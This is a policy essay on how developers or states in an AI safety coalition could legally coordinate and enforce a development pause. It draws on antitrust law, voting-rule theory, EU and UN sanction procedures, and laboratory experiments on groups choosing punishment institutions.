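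Guidance from the antitrust agencies could reduce that uncertainty. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts about cooperation on AI safety, and the most common answer was agency guidance without an exemption. Agencies can revise guidance as the technology changes, and the Justice Department can review a specific plan before companies carry it out. The FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, over Ferguson's dissent, and have since opened an inquiry into new ones.

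However, guidance does not bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general. Four subscribers brought Buist, and a favorable letter from the Justice Department would not have prevented their suit.

Congress could stop such lawsuits by creating a safe harbour, a legal protection for companies that meet set conditions. Felstead suggests amending the law on joint research to allow limits on output when developers can show that the limits reduce a risk. The process would be public, temporary and open to review, and might apply only after a trigger such as the discovery of a dangerous capability. One of the Chamber's experts replies that Congress might write rules that serve short-term politics or that new technology soon makes obsolete. A simpler objection is that if Congress can agree on which dangers justify a pause, it can require the pause instead of merely permitting it.

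Critics oppose any exemption because the companies asking for it would benefit from it. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objects to a few companies with shared commercial interests writing the rules under an antitrust waiver. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". The worry is reasonable, because companies in other industries have used safety standards to exclude competitors. But a pact that slowed only the leaders would, like Amodei's waiting period, be a poor way to protect their lead. The danger is greater if the leaders also set tests or licensing conditions that newcomers must meet, or if the exemption is broad enough to cover prices.

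The EU's rules are closer to a general safe harbour. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but it allows an exception for those that promote technical or economic progress if consumers receive a fair share of the benefit, the restriction is indispensable, and the agreement does not eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market. A pact covering every frontier developer could fail the last condition. An American exemption would not apply under European law, so a developer that sells in both markets would have to comply with both sets of rules.

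### Laws and neutral enforcers

If a statute required every frontier developer to stop when its model reached a dangerous capability, obeying it would not be a conspiracy. The waiting period that Amodei proposes for new models would work this way. Companies may also lobby together for such a law, because the Supreme Court held in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961) that the Sherman Act does not forbid joint efforts to influence legislation.

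Informal encouragement from the government does not exempt competitors from antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies that had propped up petrol prices pointed out that federal officials knew about it. The Court said that even tacit approval would not have given them immunity. The White House accord is voluntary, so Trump's signature would probably not protect its signatories if they later agreed on a slowdown. The accord has no penalties, which makes it a weak enforcement tool but lowers its antitrust risk.

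A court could also halt development without any agreement between companies. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* reports that four non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI in November under California's unfair competition law, asking a judge to stop all five from developing or releasing new models. Developers also face a separate lawsuit alleging that they agreed to slow down.

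A neutral enforcer helps less than a law does. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that when a developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, that developer pauses work on it and other developers pause work on similar models. In one version, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and decides when to pause. Felstead finds this easier to defend than a direct pact. But one company's failed test would still stop another company's work, and courts can treat separate contracts as a single agreement if each company signs because it knows that the others will. An auditor that could halt work only on the model that failed would be easier to defend, although rival developers could then gain a lead.

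Felstead also notes that the commitments, notification, verification and penalties for defection that make a pause effective prove that an agreement exists. If the safety rule itself is illegal, a court would probably refuse to enforce the penalties too, so a developer could break the rule and ignore the fine. The table applies the older cases to the seven forms of enforcement, assuming that no statute requires or permits them.

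| Form | Risk if developers act together | How to reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity alone | Low, unless they urge customers to leave | Let an independent evaluator publish |
| Peer punishment | High, as a group boycott | Each developer decides alone |
| Funded central enforcer | High if it enforces limits on training | Enforce only access, reporting and dues |
| Forfeited deposit | The same as for the rule it secures | As for a central enforcer |
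| Exclusion from shared benefits | Moderate, and high if the offender cannot compete without them | Withhold only what members created together |
| Restricted chips or cloud computing | High, as a group boycott | Leave it to governments, or to a supplier acting alone |
| Rewards for compliance | High if rivals pay a developer to delay a product | Let a government or customer pay |

A private coalition has more freedom to punish a member for locking out an evaluator than for training a model too fast. Rules on access, incident reports and dues don't restrict output, so a court would probably judge them under the rule of reason. It is also easy to prove that a member refused an evaluator or missed a payment. If members want to punish one another for training too fast, they will probably need a government to impose the limit or Congress to permit it.

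## By what voting rule could a coalition choose its enforcement?

The members of a coalition will disagree about enforcement, whether they are developers or states. A company with a strong safety record may want heavy penalties, while one that is behind on its testing may want none. To settle such disagreements they need to decide three things, and they can use a different procedure for each:

1. the voting rule, meaning how the coalition makes its decisions
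2. the enforcement rule
3. the verdict on whether a particular member has broken the safety rule

Members choose the voting rule before they know who will be accused of what. By the time they reach a verdict, they know the accused and the charge, and each member can work out whether it would benefit from a conviction.

### The cost of being outvoted

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock compared voting rules by the harm a member suffers when others outvote it and the time and bargaining it takes to reach agreement. A higher threshold reduces the harm but makes agreement harder, so the best threshold is the one that minimizes the two burdens combined.

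Suppose a coalition has ten members, and each has a 70 per cent chance of supporting any given proposal, independently of the others.

| Votes needed | Chance that a proposal passes | Chance that a member opposing it is outvoted |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 85% | 73% |
| 7 of 10 | 65% | 46% |
| 8 of 10 | 38% | 20% |
| 10 of 10 | 3% | 0% |

Unanimity protects every member completely, but only about one proposal in 35 passes. Real members would bargain, which would allow some of the other proposals to pass, though the last member to agree could demand large concessions for its vote.

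How much each drawback matters depends on what the members are deciding. They choose a voting rule rarely and live with it for years, so they can bargain slowly. But a verdict may be urgent if the accused is still training a dangerous model.

| | Choosing the voting rule | Choosing the enforcement rule | Judging a member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Protects everyone, but one holdout can delay the start | The most lenient member sets the terms | The accused can acquit itself |
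| Simple majority | A narrow majority can later rewrite the rules to suit itself | Quick, but nearly half the members may dislike the result | Convicts more cheats, and more honest members |
| Qualified majority | Prevents narrow takeovers | A minority can block penalties it finds extreme | Convicts fewer honest members, but a few allies can protect a cheat |
| Weighted votes | Members must first agree on the weights | The largest members can refuse terms they would have to pay for | A large member may be able to block its own conviction |

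At the very start, unanimity is hard to avoid, because a company or state that dislikes the voting rule can simply refuse to join.

### When every option loses to another

Majority voting works less well when there are more than two options. Suppose three members, A, B and C, are choosing whether to fine rule-breakers, exclude them from the coalition's benefits, or only disclose what they did.

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
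|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fines | Exclusion | Disclosure |
| B | Exclusion | Disclosure | Fines |
| C | Disclosure | Fines | Exclusion |

A and C prefer fines to exclusion, A and B prefer exclusion to disclosure, and B and C prefer disclosure to fines. Each option therefore loses to another by two votes to one, so whichever one the coalition adopts, two of its three members would prefer the same alternative.

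If the members vote on two options first and then vote between the winner and the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes picks the penalty. For example, fines beat exclusion in a first vote and then lose to disclosure.

A can also change the result by voting against its first choice. If it votes honestly for fines in the first vote, the coalition ends up with disclosure, A's last choice. If it votes for exclusion instead, exclusion beats fines and then beats disclosure, so A gets its second choice.

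No voting procedure can rule out all such problems. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow considered procedures that combine members' rankings of three or more options into one consistent group ranking. He required a procedure to work for any set of individual rankings, to place one option above another if every member does, and to compare two options using only the members' rankings of those two. Arrow proved that a procedure can meet these conditions only by making one member a dictator, whose ranking becomes the group's. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved a related result for procedures that pick a single winner without using chance. If at least three options can win and no member is a dictator, a member can sometimes get a better outcome by misstating its preferences.

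These theorems show that a coalition has to give up at least one requirement for its voting procedure, not that it will often run into a cycle. The easiest requirement to give up is that the procedure work for every possible set of rankings, because members' rankings often follow a pattern.

One such pattern is a scale of severity, from disclosure through fines to exclusion. Members have single-peaked preferences if each has a favourite point on the scale and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. A and C have such preferences, but B does not. It ranks exclusion first but prefers disclosure to fines, perhaps because it thinks fines let rich companies buy permission to cheat. If B ranked fines second instead, fines would beat exclusion with the votes of A and C, and disclosure with the votes of A and B. The cycle would disappear, and fines would win in any order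 of voting.

Suppose five members are voting on the size of a fine, and they want 0, 50, 90, 200 and 500. The median, 90, beats any other amount in a majority vote. The member that wants 500 gains nothing by demanding 5,000, since the median is still 90. If the coalition used the average instead, that exaggeration would raise the fine from 168 to 1,068.

A median fine may still be too small. With the chances of punishment used earlier, deterring a breach worth 40 to the cheat takes a fine above 89. If the median member had wanted 60, the coalition would have agreed on a fine too small to deter the breach. It could avoid this by having inspectors estimate the smallest fine that deters and letting members vote only on amounts above it.

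Cycles can also return if members vote on two things together, such as the size of a fine and the standard of proof. Voting on each separately is safer, but it works well only if the fine a member wants doesn't depend much on the standard of proof.

### Votes in proportion to size

A leading developer or a powerful state may refuse a rule that gives it the same vote as a small one. The International Monetary Fund gives members votes largely in proportion to their economic size and requires 85 per cent of the votes to amend its founding agreement. The United States has more than 15 per cent, so it can block an amendment alone.

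Voting weights are a poor guide to power, though. Suppose three members have 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a decision takes 51. The first member can win with either of the others, but the other two have only 50 votes together and fall short. The member with 49 votes therefore has exactly as much power as the member with one, because either can win only by joining the first.

Small changes to the quota or the weights can have large effects on members' power. If the quota rises from 51 to 52, the third member can no longer help anyone win, so it has no power. If the quota stays at 51 but the first member gives one vote to the third, the weights become 49, 49 and 2. Any two members can then win, so all three have equal power and the first loses its veto.

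Members of an AI coalition could weight votes by computing power, revenue or contributions to the budget. Because the weights determine which combinations of members can win a vote, members should list those combinations before they sign. They would also need to agree on how often to update the weights, because a developer's computing power can double in a year, and a threshold that once took three members to reach might soon take two.

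### Rules that survive their own amendment

Buchanan and Tullock pointed out that a group needs some rule for choosing its voting rule, and then another rule for choosing that one. In *Choosing How to Choose*, Barbera and Jackson (2000) instead ask which voting rules a group would keep once it had them.

In the model, members vote on proposals to change the status quo. Each member knows its own probability of favouring change, but not yet what the proposals will be. A voting rule is the number of votes a proposal needs to pass. A rule is self-stable if, when members vote under it, no other rule could get enough votes to replace it.

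Suppose an AI coalition has ten members, six of which might usually want tougher enforcement and four of which might usually resist it. Each of the six favours change 99 per cent of the time, and each of the four 1 per cent of the time. Each of the six would like proposals to need four votes, because that is the smallest number of supporters at which it is more likely than not to be one of them. If only three members support a proposal, they almost certainly all come from the six, so any one of the six has slightly less than an even chance of being among them. With four supporters, the chance is about two in three. By the same reasoning, each of the four resisters would like proposals to need eight votes.

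Simple majority rule does not last in this coalition. It requires six votes, so the six members who want a lower threshold can reduce it to four. The resisters then have enough votes to raise it again. Only thresholds of seven and eight are self-stable, because neither side has enough votes to change them.

Simple majority lasts if all members are equally likely to favour change, even if they are all very cautious, because each expects to be in the larger camp more often than in the smaller one. Some groups have no self-stable rule. In one of Barbera and Jackson's examples with five members, two members can raise the threshold from two votes to three, and the other three can then lower it again.

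A group can keep its voting rule stable by setting a separate threshold for changing it. Barbera and Jackson prove that simple majority for ordinary business, with unanimity for changing that rule, is self-stable in every group in their model. At least one member always does not want a threshold higher than simple majority, and at least one does not want a lower one, so no change gets unanimous support. Requiring two thirds for changes is not always enough. In a group of 16, 11 members who nearly always favour change have enough votes to lower the threshold.

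If changing a voting threshold takes fewer votes than meeting it, a majority too small to meet the threshold can lower it. This happened in California, where school bonds needed two thirds of the vote but a simple majority of voters could change that requirement. In 2000, 53.4 per cent voted to lower it to 55 per cent.

This is a reason for an AI coalition to make its voting rule harder to change than its penalties. But unanimity lets one member preserve a rule that no longer works, a serious drawback in a field that changes this fast. The model also assumes that each member has one vote and cannot leave or ignore a decision.

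### Majority decisions without an enforcer

States can ignore decisions they dislike. In *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, Maggi and Morelli (2003) ask when an outvoted member would comply anyway.

Their members repeatedly vote on whether to take some joint action, which succeeds only if everyone takes part. Each time, some members gain from the action and others lose. Nobody knows in advance which side of future votes it will be on. An outvoted member can refuse to take part, but if it does, the others stop cooperating for good. It complies if

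loss from complying ≤ δ / (1 − δ) × average value of membership per vote

Here δ is how much a member values a benefit at the next vote compared with the same benefit now. If the member values the two equally, δ is 1. Impatience lowers δ, and so does the risk that the member will no longer be in the coalition at the next vote. More frequent votes raise δ.

Suppose that in the same ten-member coalition, each supporter of a joint action gains 4 and each opponent loses 5. Each member again has a 70 per cent chance of being a supporter. Total gains exceed total losses if at least six members are in favour, so a threshold of six is the most valuable rule.

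| Votes needed | Average value to each member per vote | Smallest δ at which outvoted members comply |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 1.43 | 0.78 |
| 8 of 10 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 10 of 10 | 0.11 | None needed |

Raising the threshold from six to eight makes compliance harder to sustain. An outvoted member still loses 5 by complying, but the coalition is worth less to it because members agree to fewer useful things. Only unanimity solves this problem, since nobody is outvoted. Maggi and Morelli therefore find that members should use the most valuable majority rule if they are patient enough and unanimity if they are not, rather than any threshold in between.

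If a developer or state thinks there is a one-in-four chance that it will be far enough ahead by the next vote to do without the coalition, its δ is at most 0.75. That is too low for majority rule in this example, so the coalition would have to use unanimity, which is worth less than a tenth as much.

Maggi and Morelli also find several things that help a coalition sustain majority rule. One is that its members tend to agree. Moderately patient members can use majority rule for technical questions and keep unanimity for sensitive ones, as the European Union does. An AI coalition might decide on the format of incident reports by majority and on limits to training by unanimity. Supporters can also compensate the members they outvote, though this tempts a supporter to vote no to collect the payment. The threat of expulsion would deter a member from refusing to comply as effectively as the threat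 of a general collapse, and the other members would have less reason to relent.

The members in the model are all alike. Maggi and Morelli suspect that if some were more powerful, the best rule might give only those members a veto, because they have less to lose if cooperation ends. *Optimal Voting Rules for International Organizations* (2020) addresses a similar question and finds that the best arrangement amounts to a set of voting weights, which in some cases resemble the distribution of voting power in the United Nations.

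A more important difference is that members who stay out of a joint action in this model get little or nothing from it. Free riders on a safety rule do benefit, so even members that voted for the rule may be tempted to cheat. An AI coalition would therefore probably need more patient members than the table shows.

### The threshold for a guilty verdict

A verdict has only two results, so the theorems about three or more options do not apply. Majority votes cannot cycle, and a member does best by voting for the result it wants. But the coalition needs members to vote according to the evidence, and a competitor of the accused may want a conviction even when the evidence is weak.

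Suppose for now that members vote honestly. One of the ten is accused, and the other nine vote. Each votes independently, with a 70 per cent chance of voting guilty if the accused cheated and a 20 per cent chance if it did not. The compliance condition then gives the smallest penalty that deters a breach worth 40.

| Votes needed to convict | Chance of convicting a cheat | Chance of convicting an honest member | Smallest penalty that deters |
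|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 90% | 2.0% | 45 |
| 6 of 9 | 73% | 0.3% | 55 |
| 7 of 9 | 46% | 0.03% | 86 |
| 9 of 9 | 4% | Almost 0 | 991 |

Moving from a simple majority to two thirds raises the necessary penalty by about a fifth and prevents more than four in five false convictions, which seems a worthwhile trade-off. Requiring unanimity would let nearly every cheat escape. The nine voters would probably read the same inspectors' report, so they would often make the same mistake. A higher threshold would therefore protect honest members less than the table suggests.

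The accused member should have no vote, but it is harder to allow for members whose friends or interests are at stake, because they can still vote to block enforcement. In 2003, when France and Germany were both over the EU's deficit limit, each helped block a step toward sanctions against the other.

### The EU reverses the vote

EU treaties limit a government's annual deficit to 3 per cent of GDP. The European Commission watches national budgets and recommends action, and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, decides. In 2003 the Commission recommended that the Council find France and Germany had done too little to reduce their deficits and order them to do more. The next steps could have led to sanctions.

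The Council voted on 25 November, and the recommendations fell short of the required majority (European Court of Justice, *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-27/04*, 2004). France and Germany could each vote on the other's case but not on their own. The same day, the Council adopted its own conclusions, which put both procedures on hold. The Mail & Guardian reported that the Netherlands, Spain, Austria and Finland, which had kept their deficits down, loudly condemned the decision.

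The Commission took the Council to court and won only in part. The judges annulled the Council's conclusions because the rules did not allow it to suspend a procedure on those grounds or to rewrite its earlier recommendations without a new proposal from the Commission. But they could not annul the failed vote, because a vote that misses its majority produces no decision.

In 2011 the EU reversed the voting rule for fines on countries that use the euro, so that a fine stands unless a qualified majority of the Council rejects it. The regulation's preamble says that the Council's role in sanctions "should be limited" (Official Journal of the European Union, 2011). Under the chapter on *Sanctions in the Corrective Part of the Stability and Growth Pact*, the Council must first find that a government has taken no effective action. The Commission then recommends a fine within 20 days, and the Council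 has ten days to reject it.

The effect is easiest to see in the coalition where nine members judge the tenth and six votes make a decision. If six must approve a penalty, four allies of the accused can block it. If the penalty stands unless six reject it, the accused needs six allies. Members that would rather not take sides also count in favour of the penalty instead of against it. (The World Trade Organization's rules go further still, since a ruling in a trade dispute stands unless every member agrees to reject it.)

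Fifteen years later, the EU has yet to fine any country for an excessive deficit. Spain and Portugal came close a decade ago, but the Commission decided not to punish them, according to The Insider's *Еврокомиссия собралась впервые оштрафовать страну ЕС за слишком высокие расходы*. Reversing the vote makes it harder for ministers to stop a fine, but it has no effect if the Commission never recommends one. The Council must also still make a finding by the usual majority before there can be a fine.

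Bulgaria may become the first country to pay a fine under the EU's deficit procedure. The EU opened a procedure against it in July 2026, and on 24 November the Commission recommended that the Council find both Bulgaria and Hungary in breach. BNT's *European Commission Recommended that Bulgaria Be Fined for Non-Compliance* reports that this finding would trigger a fine of up to 0.02 per cent of GDP for Bulgaria, which uses the euro. Fakti.bg's *EC recommends a fine for Bulgaria over excessive deficit* puts the likely fine at about €25 million. Ministers are due to decide on 11 December.

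The fine is very small, a tenth of the 0.2 per cent set by the 2011 regulation. The Commission expects Bulgaria's deficit to reach 5 per cent of GDP this year, so its borrowing above the limit is about a hundred times the fine. Extra borrowing has drawbacks, but the fine would hardly deter a government that wanted to spend the money. Bulgaria could lose more if the EU later restricted its payments to the country, which the Commission has warned might happen.

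The Commission has put eight of the ten open procedures on hold, including those against France and Italy, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forecasts sharp fiscal challenges by 2027, urges action on skills shortages*. It also found that the French and Italian draft budgets for 2027 comply with the rules, so an outsider cannot easily tell whether the Commission was lenient toward large countries or judged them correctly.

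An AI coalition that reversed the vote, so that recommended penalties stand by default, would face the same doubt about its inspectorate. The most important decision would be whether to recommend a penalty, and a powerful member will pressure the inspectors over it. The coalition could protect the inspectors by giving them long terms and secure funding, and by making them publish their reasons when they find a breach but recommend no penalty.

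### Nuclear inspectors and the veto

Under nuclear safeguards, one body judges whether a state has broken its obligations and another imposes the heaviest penalties. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. If they find a problem, the agency's 35-member Board of Governors decides by simple majority whether the state has broken its obligations, and no member has a veto.

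The Board can withdraw the agency's technical help, but it cannot impose economic sanctions. To seek sanctions, it has to refer the case to the UN Security Council, where a resolution needs nine of 15 votes and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. The UN Charter lets a permanent member vote on sanctions against itself.

The outcome of a referral therefore depends on politics among the Security Council's five permanent members. The Board reported North Korea to the Council in February 2003, but the Council imposed no sanctions until 2006, the year North Korea tested a nuclear weapon. The Board reported Iran in February 2006, and the first sanctions followed that December.

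The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a procedure for restoring UN sanctions. The Security Council agreed to lift its sanctions, but if any party to the deal notified it of a serious breach, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, and so use its veto to restore sanctions instead of blocking them. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the UN restored the sanctions a month later, although Russia and China denied that this was legally valid.

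If a coalition of states referred breaches to the Security Council, the United States and China could each veto any sanctions against it for failing to control its developers. If a technical board found a breach by majority vote, the finding would still be useful, because other states could cite it when they restricted trade with the offender or refused to use its models. But each state would bear the burden of its own measures, as in peer punishment.

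Reversing the vote, so that penalties apply unless members vote to stop them, would prevent either government from using its veto to block penalties only if both accepted the procedure in advance. In 2015 the permanent members of the UN Security Council agreed to such a procedure for restoring penalties on Iran, but they have never agreed to one that could impose penalties on themselves.

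## What do people choose when they can vote on punishment?

Researchers have let people choose their own enforcement rules in two main ways. In some experiments, each player can move between groups with different rules. In others, a fixed group has to agree on a rule or vote on one. Only the first design lets players get away from cheats by changing groups.

### Moving to a group with sanctions

*The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach, 2006) reports the best-known experiment in which players could move between communities. Its 84 participants played 30 rounds in populations of 12 and chose one of two communities at the start of each round. In both, they played a public goods game with 20 tokens each and the same multiplier of 1.6 as in the four-player game, and only members of a community shared its proceeds. Everyone then received another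 20 tokens. In one community players kept these, but in the other they could spend them to punish or reward each other. Each token spent on punishment took three tokens from its target, and each token spent on a reward gave its target one.

If everyone in a community contributed everything and nobody punished, each member earned 52 tokens per round, compared with 40 if nobody contributed. But in a community of 12, members got back only about 0.13 tokens for each token they contributed, so the temptation to hold back was even stronger than in the four-player game.

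In the first round, 63 per cent of players chose the community without sanctions, and they earned about 5 tokens more than the others. But after round 5, players in the community with sanctions earned an average of 47 tokens, while those in the other earned 41. By the final round, 93 per cent had chosen sanctions.

Seven populations in a single laboratory are limited evidence, so Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European cities, using the original software and instructions (*The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, 2023).

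| | Chose sanctions, first round | Chose sanctions, last round | Contribution with sanctions, last round | Earnings with / without sanctions, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 37% | 93% | 19.3 | 51.4 / 41.9 |
| Zurich | 60% | 97% | 19.8 | 50.1 / 41.2 |
| Utrecht | 56% | 92% | 18.2 | 49.1 / 41.3 |
| Valencia | 69% | 92% | 10.7 | 45.3 / 40.8 |
| Nuremberg | 55% | 88% | 18.9 | 50.6 / 42.0 |
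| Warsaw | 53% | 83% | 18.0 | 45.8 / 41.4 |
| Bologna | 59% | 81% | 16.1 | 48.0 / 41.8 |
| Oxford | 57% | 64% | 14.4 | 42.6 / 41.3 |

Five cities met all the criteria that Lo Iacono and colleagues set in advance. Warsaw and Oxford failed because players with sanctions did not earn significantly more there in the final round. In Oxford, more than a third of players also ended up in the community without sanctions. Valencia passed, but its players contributed only about half their tokens, and sanctions took about ten rounds to pay off.

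The initial reluctance to accept sanctions did not replicate. In every city, at least a slight majority chose sanctions from the first round, although the majority was statistically significant only in Zurich and Valencia. Players with sanctions again earned less in the first round in every city.

Most players who contributed a lot left punishment to others. On average, only 16 to 30 per cent of them punished anyone, depending on the city. Sanctions were usually still worthwhile, so a community can tolerate a good deal of this second-order free riding if enough members are willing to punish.

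This experiment is a poor model of AI safety because players in the community without sanctions got nothing from contributions made in the other. A free rider whose neighbours had moved to the other community therefore had nobody left to exploit. By contrast, outsiders to an AI coalition would still benefit from a lower risk of catastrophe.

### When outsiders benefit too

Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl studied this harder case in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (2009). Their subjects in Amsterdam played 20 rounds in fixed groups of four. One version used the payoffs of the basic four-player game, with 20 points for each player and a return of 0.4 on every point contributed.

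Before contributing, each player said whether they were willing to join an organisation that would make its members contribute everything. Those who were willing learned how many they were and then voted. The organisation came into existence only if all of them agreed. It cost 2 points per round, which its members shared. Outsiders paid nothing and could keep their points, in which case these were the earnings:

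| Members | Each member earns | Each outsider earns |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 |
| Two | 15 | 36 |
| Three | 23.3 | 44 |
| Four | 31.5 | – |

Three selfish players should be willing to form the organisation without the fourth, because each earns 3.3 points more than it would with no organisation. The fourth should stay out, because it earns 44 points outside and only 31.5 inside.

The players mostly refused to set up the organisation if one of them stayed out. When exactly three were willing to join, they set it up only 23 per cent of the time. When all four were willing, they did so 69 per cent of the time, rising to 94 per cent in the last five rounds. Of the 95 organisations that formed, 79 included everyone.

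A player who blocked an organisation of three gave up 3.3 points and deprived the outsider of 24. Kosfeld and colleagues explain this with a model in which players dislike earning less than others. A player's satisfaction is their own earnings minus α times the amount by which others are ahead, averaged over the three other players. The outsider earns 20.7 points more than each member, and the members all earn the same, so the average is 6.9. With an α of 0.48, this gap lowers a member's satisfaction by 3.3 points, which cancels their gain from the organisation, so anyone with a higher α votes no.

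The refusals may also have been partly strategic, since the same four people met every round and refusing might push the holdout to join next time.

The option to form an organisation roughly doubled average contributions, from 5.0 points to 10.6, although players formed one in only 43 per cent of rounds. In a second version, each contributed point returned 0.65, so an organisation needed only two members for them to benefit. Players then formed organisations more often and were somewhat more willing to leave people out. But contributions were already high in groups that could not form organisations, and the difference between 14.1 and 12.4 points was not statistically significant.

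Enforcement was easy in this experiment because the organisation automatically took its members' full contributions. Members couldn't cheat, so nobody had to decide whether to punish them. Kosfeld and colleagues also ran a version with 52 people in which members could hold back but would be penalised for it. Those players learned more slowly but otherwise behaved in much the same way.

### More members, more vetoes

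In *The detrimental effect of group size on institution formation*, Detemple and Kosfeld (2025) had 308 students play a similar game in small groups of 4 or larger groups of 8 or 12. Each student started each round with 10 points. They set the returns so that members gained slightly if half the group joined, whatever the group's size.

| | Groups of 4 | Groups of 8 | Groups of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
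| Rounds in which an organisation formed | 39% | 15% | 11% |
| Attempts in which everyone was willing to join | 37% | 12% | 2% |
| Success rate when at least three quarters, but not all, were willing | 44% | 11% | 13% |
| Average contribution, out of 10 | 6.0 | 3.2 | 2.4 |

At every group size, most players would accept an organisation that left out a few people, but about a fifth always voted against such an organisation. Nearly all of these objectors voted in favour when everyone was willing to join, so they were not hostile to enforcement itself.

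Because the vote had to be unanimous, one objector could block it. If each player has a one-in-five chance of being an objector, and all but one member of the group want to join, the chance that there is no objector among those willing to join is 51 per cent in a group of four, 21 per cent in a group of eight and 9 per cent in a group of 12. Larger groups failed more often, even though their members were no more likely to object.

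Insisting on full membership also worked less well in larger groups. After a failed vote in which most players had been willing to join, a holdout joined in the next round 45 per cent of the time in groups of four and 28 per cent of the time in the larger groups.

This result is discouraging for a broad AI coalition. Five of the companies that signed the White House accord develop frontier models, and adding the leading Chinese developers would bring the group close to the sizes at which the students usually failed. An agreement between only the United States and China would keep the group small, but each government would then have to control several developers.

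One remedy would be to let a coalition go ahead when a qualified majority supports it. Detemple and Kosfeld are sceptical, because collective action problems often arise where no authority can make an outvoted member comply. A developer that objected to an incomplete coalition could leave it. Some objectors might still stay once the coalition existed, but the experiment could not test this because it gave every objector a veto.

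Asking less of members doesn't seem to help either. Detemple and Kosfeld cite an experiment by Astrid Dannenberg and others in which groups of ten could choose their own minimum contribution. These groups did no better than groups whose members had to contribute everything.

### What wins the vote

In the experiments described so far, players could only accept or reject a ready-made enforcement system. When they can also design it, they are wary of giving one another unlimited power to punish.

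Ertan, Page and Putterman (2009), in *Who to Punish?*, let groups vote on whether members could punish people who had contributed less than average, and whether they could punish people who had contributed more. No group voted to allow punishment of high contributors. Many groups began by banning punishment altogether, but most eventually allowed members to punish low contributors. Those groups had high contributions and high earnings.

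A similar rule would protect careful developers from rivals that wanted to punish them for raising the standard. But developers have unequal resources, which makes "less than average" hard to define. Suppose one developer has 100 units of computing power, another has 10, and each uses a tenth of its total for safety tests. They use 10 units and 1 unit, so the average is 5.5, and the smaller developer could be punished even though it is just as careful. Measuring contributions as a share of resources would solve this, but the coalition would then have to verify each developer's total computing power too.

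In *Choosing the Carrot or the Stick?* (Sutter, Haigner and Kocher, 2010), groups voted on whether to add rewards or punishments to a public goods game or leave it unchanged. Groups that added something typically chose rewards, although punishment was more effective at keeping contributions high. Members of an AI coalition might well vote for prizes and preferential contracts over fines too, but their vote would not be evidence that rewards work better.

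In *Self-Organization for Collective Action*, Markussen, Putterman and Tyran (2014) had groups choose between formal sanctions, which carried a fixed charge, informal sanctions by other players, and no sanctions. If players care only about money, they should choose a formal scheme whenever it costs less than the extra cooperation is worth. Players chose informal sanctions surprisingly often, and used them successfully. They were less likely to choose formal sanctions when the charge was higher. Developers or states might therefore vote against an expensive inspectorate even if its benefits would exceed its cost.

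Groups can also elect a single judge to make all decisions about sanctions. When Ernst Fehr and Tony Williams let some groups do this, the punishment of cooperative players almost disappeared. An AI coalition would have more trouble finding a judge, because hardly anyone who can assess frontier models is independent of the companies that build them.

### Voting once or shopping around

How people make the choice can reverse the result. In *Democratic Decisions Establish Stable Authorities that Overcome the Paradox of Second-Order Punishment*, Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues (2014) let people choose between two communities. Both had an authority that punished free riders, but in one, the authority also punished members who contributed to the public good without paying for the authority.

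Players tended to choose the community that excused people from paying when they could move between communities throughout the game, but they preferred the stricter one when they had to vote once for the whole game and accept the majority's decision.

The common fund in the four-player game shows why. Each member earns 30 if all pay in full, but 32 if it alone skips the charge, so a lenient community attracts anyone who expects the others to keep paying. In a binding vote, a member cannot choose leniency for itself alone. If the group votes for a lenient fund and everyone then skips the charge, the fund cannot punish anybody, contributions collapse, and each member earns 20. Members are therefore choosing between 30 and 20 when they vote, and 32 is no longer an option.

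A coalition that wants members to pay for enforcement should set the penalty for unpaid dues in a single founding vote. If several pacts with different dues compete for members, developers may move to the one with the lowest dues.

### Does having voted change behaviour?

People often cooperate more under a rule they have chosen than under the same rule imposed by someone else. Sutter and colleagues found that this difference was large. Markussen and colleagues found that voting made two kinds of sanctions more effective: informal sanctions and formal sanctions too weak to deter a selfish player.

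Such comparisons can mislead because groups that vote for penalties may contain more cooperative people. Suppose that under a penalty, people who voted for it cooperate 70 per cent of the time and people who voted against it 40 per cent, whether their group adopted it or the experimenters imposed it. If supporters make up 80 per cent of the groups that adopt the penalty by vote, those groups cooperate 64 per cent of the time. If supporters make up half of the groups on which the experimenters impose it, those groups cooperate 55 per cent of the time. The 9-point difference would look like an effect of voting, but it comes entirely from the larger share of supporters in the groups that adopted the penalty.

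In *Institutions and Behavior* (Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman, 2010), subjects first played a prisoner's dilemma, then voted on whether to change the payoffs to penalise anyone who exploited a cooperative partner. A computer randomly honoured or ignored each group's vote. If it ignored the vote, it also chose at random whether to introduce the penalty.

Some people who had voted for the penalty got it because their group chose it, and others because the computer imposed it. Both faced the same payoffs, and chance had determined whether their group's vote counted. Comparing only people who voted the same way removes the difference in the mix of voters that produced the 9 points. Dal Bó and colleagues still found that the penalty raised cooperation more when the group had chosen it.

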